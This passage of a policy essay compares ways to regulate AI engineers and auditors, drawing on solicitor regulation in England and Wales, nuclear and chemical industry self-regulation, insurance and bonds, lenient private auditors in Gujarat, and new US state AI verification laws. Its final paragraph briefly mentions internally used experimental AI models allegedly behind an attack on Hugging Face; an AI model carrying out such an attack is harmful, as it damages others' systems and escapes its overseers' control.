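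A falling deficiency rate could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors, and investors cannot tell which. Supervision of AI engineers would raise the same problem. As a precaution, a second team that the supervisor did not appoint could repeat a random sample of the inspections and publish how often its findings differed.

### Lawyers in England and Wales

The Law Society used to both represent and regulate solicitors, who make up most of the lawyers in England and Wales. The Bar Council did the same for barristers. The UK government warned in a white paper that having both roles might lead such bodies to neglect clients, particularly when handling complaints, and that some of their rules limited competition. The Legal Services Act 2007 separated the two roles.

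The Solicitors Regulation Authority now sets solicitors' standards, decides who qualifies and investigates misconduct. It can fine solicitors, and an independent tribunal can strike them off. The Legal Ombudsman handles complaints about poor service, and the Legal Services Board supervises the regulators. The Legal Services Act 2007 let people who are not lawyers own law firms. English law reserves only a few tasks for authorised lawyers, such as conducting court cases, so other people may sell most kinds of legal advice.

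Complaint handling had started to improve before the new system was fully running. The Legal Services Complaints Commissioner (2009), an outside official who supervised the Law Society's complaint handling, reported in June 2009 that it had improved. Earlier that year she had judged the Law Society's plan inadequate and imposed a penalty, and the Society then agreed to put £275,000 into client care. She was partly assessing her own work, but her report suggests that an outsider with the power to impose penalties can improve a profession's complaint handling without taking it over.

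Recent figures are less encouraging. In 2025/26 the ombudsman received 14,259 complaints, 37% more than the year before, and found poor service in 72% of those it investigated, according to the Legal Ombudsman's *2025/26 annual complaints data and insight*. The rate was 65% in 2022/23, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *LeO reveals ‘significant rise’ in demand for help*. In 2025/26 lawyers had handled the original complaint unreasonably in 46% of the investigated cases, down from 49% the year before. The ombudsman aims to resolve 80% of simple complaints within 325 days but managed only 28%, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman*.

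Most satisfied clients never contact the ombudsman, so 72% does not show how often clients in general receive poor service. The figures also do not compare the new system with the old one, so they cannot establish whether the reform helped.

The SRA has had more serious failures. Clients lost about £100 million when the law firms Axiom Ince and PM Law collapsed. After Axiom Ince collapsed, the Legal Services Board (LSB) ordered the SRA to get better at identifying risks. PM Law collapsed in February 2026, and a review found similar weaknesses in the SRA's supervision of it, some of which the SRA had known about since 2023. *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers* announces further targets and more frequent independent checks. The LSB can fine the SRA or take over its work, but it cannot choose who sits on the SRA's board.

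These measures are unusual. *UK Legal Services Board sanctions Solicitors Regulation Authority* (So, 2026) reports that the SRA's public censure in March 2026 was only the second that the Legal Services Board had ever issued. The first, in 2018, was against the Law Society, for breaking the rules that separate it from the SRA. The profession's representatives had not fully kept out of regulation even after the law separated representation from regulation.

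The Law Society, in turn, blames the Legal Services Board. New Law Journal's *Super-regulator's 'light touch' criticised* (2026) quotes the Society's president as saying that the Board relied on regulators' reports about themselves, and so rated the SRA well while major failures were under way. The Law Society lost its regulatory role in the reform and may be inclined to criticise the system that replaced it, but the dates support its complaint. Independence removes one motive for leniency, but a regulator also needs investigators who can trace missing money, and its supervisor needs to read case files instead of relying on the regulator's summary.

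### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Companies can also inspect one another without deciding who may enter their industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. INPO writes standards of good practice. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each plant and grades it. Chief executives see how their plants compare with others, but the public does not. The operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

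The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can close a plant, but INPO cannot. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, showed how much INPO depended on this power. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the directors of the plant's owner that management was to blame, and the top executives left.

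Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period and no group of reactors remained outside INPO for comparison.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required members to follow its codes on pollution and safety. But companies assessed their own compliance, and the association did not expel those that fell short. King and Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using pollution figures that companies must report to the government. Members improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their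 line of business were also more likely to join, possibly because they had the most to gain from the programme's good name.

Pollution may be a particularly hard test of voluntary standards, because most of the harm falls on neighbours. A later study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care reduced accidents, which can also destroy a company's plant. Voluntary standards may work better where companies would suffer from their own carelessness.

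Nuclear operators had stronger reasons than chemical companies to take their programme seriously. People from other companies inspected their plants, and the NRC could act if they ignored the results. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and the law makes every reactor operator help pay compensation after a very large accident. Most operators were also local monopolies at the time, so they lost no customers by helping one another.

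Like nuclear operators, frontier AI companies are few, and a disaster at one would damage the reputation of the rest. But they compete for the same customers, and no American agency licenses their models or can shut them down as the NRC can shut down a reactor. An AI institute modelled on INPO would have good inspectors but could do little about a company that ignored them.

### Certificates, deposits and insurance

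A certification body's heaviest penalty is to withdraw the certificate, which matters only if employers pay more for certified engineers. Suppose they pay an extra $10,000 a year. At the 10% discount rate used in the deterrence condition, permanently losing the certificate would cost an engineer $100,000 in present value. If the body caught half of all violations, it could deter those that would gain an engineer up to $50,000. A compulsory licence worth $30,000 a year could deter violations with gains three times as large, though part of its value might come from keeping competent people out.

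A large refundable deposit could deter more, but if joining is voluntary, an engineer who expects to break the rules will not pay it.

American public construction shows how a government can solve this problem as a customer. A builder who wins a large federal contract must buy a bond from a surety company, which pays if the builder fails to finish the job. Any builder who can find a surety may bid. The sureties compete for business, but they still have a reason to reject unreliable builders because they risk their own money.

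Insurance for AI companies could work similarly. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. An insurer would have to charge at least $1 million a year to cover it. If a $300,000 safety test halved the risk, the insurer could reduce the premium by $500,000, and the company would save money by running the test. The insurer would need to know which tests reduce the risk. This is easier to determine for a tool that reads scans than for the most capable models.

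Insurers would also care less about the largest disasters. If the company and its insurer could pay $1 billion between them, they would bear only 1% of the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe. A policy covers only harm that the company is legally required to pay for, so weak liability law would also reduce the insurer's interest in safety.

### How competing certifiers become lenient

If one body issued all the certificates, it could raise its fees or fail competent people without losing business. Competition between certifiers prevents this but creates a different problem when companies choose their own inspectors.

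Suppose a company loses $10 million if its new model fails a safety audit and is delayed. A strict certifier has a 20% chance of failing the model, and a lenient one has a 5% chance, so choosing the lenient certifier saves the company $1.5 million on average. If both charge $200,000, the lenient certifier would still be cheaper for the company overall even if the strict one waived its fee.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that auditors reported only 7% of the factories as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they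 audited cut their pollution. Certifiers can therefore compete without becoming lenient if someone other than the companies they certify chooses and pays them. In Gujarat, though, the law required the audits. If certification were voluntary, a company might refuse an auditor it had not chosen.

### Sharma's safeguards

Sharma would keep the compulsory licence but limit what engineers could do with it. She would give seats on the licensing board to lay members with a particular interest in strict enforcement. A separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards, as the SEC does in accounting. Lenient boards are often underfunded and opaque, so she also wants the government to fund discipline properly and make it more transparent.

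The research on auditors supports her case for outside enforcement, since investors' trust rose after inspectors from outside the profession took over. But the PCAOB's recent history shows that a new administration can quickly change a profession's supervisors and their budget. The largest AI companies would have good reason to lobby for such changes.

An outside enforcer would not stop the board from making entry too hard. Antitrust law already encourages states to supervise boards run by practitioners, as the *North Carolina Dental* case showed, but a supervisor can easily approve a needlessly difficult exam without realising it. The board could be required to give the exam to a sample of engineers with good safety records. If many of them failed, the exam would probably be testing something other than safety.

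### Britain's assurance profession

British policy on AI assurance has so far avoided licences. DSIT's 2025 roadmap counted more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market, valued it at about £1 billion in 2024, and estimated that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent firms that check other companies' systems make up only a small part of the market.

The consortium that is to write the voluntary code of ethics aims to promote both economic growth and trust in AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). These aims can conflict, because a strict inspector will sometimes delay a profitable product. Keir Starmer's government left office in 2026 after publishing the roadmap, so the roadmap's later stages depend on his successors.

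A voluntary code does not keep anyone out of the profession, but an inspector who breaks it can carry on working. The penalty for breaking it would be much heavier if hospitals and government departments refused reports from inspectors found to have done so.

### Private verifiers in the United States

Several American states have passed laws on private organisations that check AI systems. California's governor signed the best-known, SB 813, in September 2026, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as official verifiers. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements and poor security. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors, according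 to CIO Dive.

No company has to hire a verifier. Ignoring a verifier's standards does not by itself make a company liable for harm. In a lawsuit, a proper audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission and required the state to write minimum safety standards. Legislators removed both provisions in August, which BSA, a software industry group, welcomed.

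SB 813 lets a company pay its own verifier, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The company can still switch to a more lenient verifier next time. California could follow the Gujarat experiment by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, though companies might then decline to take part. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, who may favour their employers, as the boiler code's officials did.

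Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that is the first state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Large developers will have to hire auditors to check whether they are complying with the law. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin later. The law does not require any engineer to hold a licence.

Other plans are at an earlier stage. Fathom (2026), an organisation that campaigns for such verification, reported that two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 to create a competitive market of verifiers for frontier models. It also reported that Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April and that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme.

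### What enforcement each design gives up

The table compares the heaviest penalty under each design with the easiest way to avoid it.

| Design | Heaviest penalty | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma's compulsory licence | Loss of the right to build commercial AI products | Move to exempt research |
| Voluntary certificate for engineers | Loss of the certificate | Work for an employer that does not ask for one |
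| Voluntary deposit | Loss of the deposit | Never pay one |
| Voluntary insurance | A higher premium or no cover | Go without insurance |
| California's voluntary verification | A bad report | Hire a more lenient verifier, or none |
| Illinois's compulsory audit | A bad report, which may show that the company broke the law | Hire a more lenient auditor |

The most careless people and companies are the least likely to take part in any voluntary scheme. If large customers such as hospitals and governments bought AI systems only from companies with insurance and a certificate from an approved certifier, a careless company would lose those sales, while any competent newcomer could still qualify.

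Customers have no such influence over models that a company uses only internally, such as the experimental ones allegedly behind the attack on Hugging Face. The government would have to require inspections before the company ran these models. It could do that without limiting the number of engineers or inspectors, but someone would need the legal power to enter the company and stop the work.
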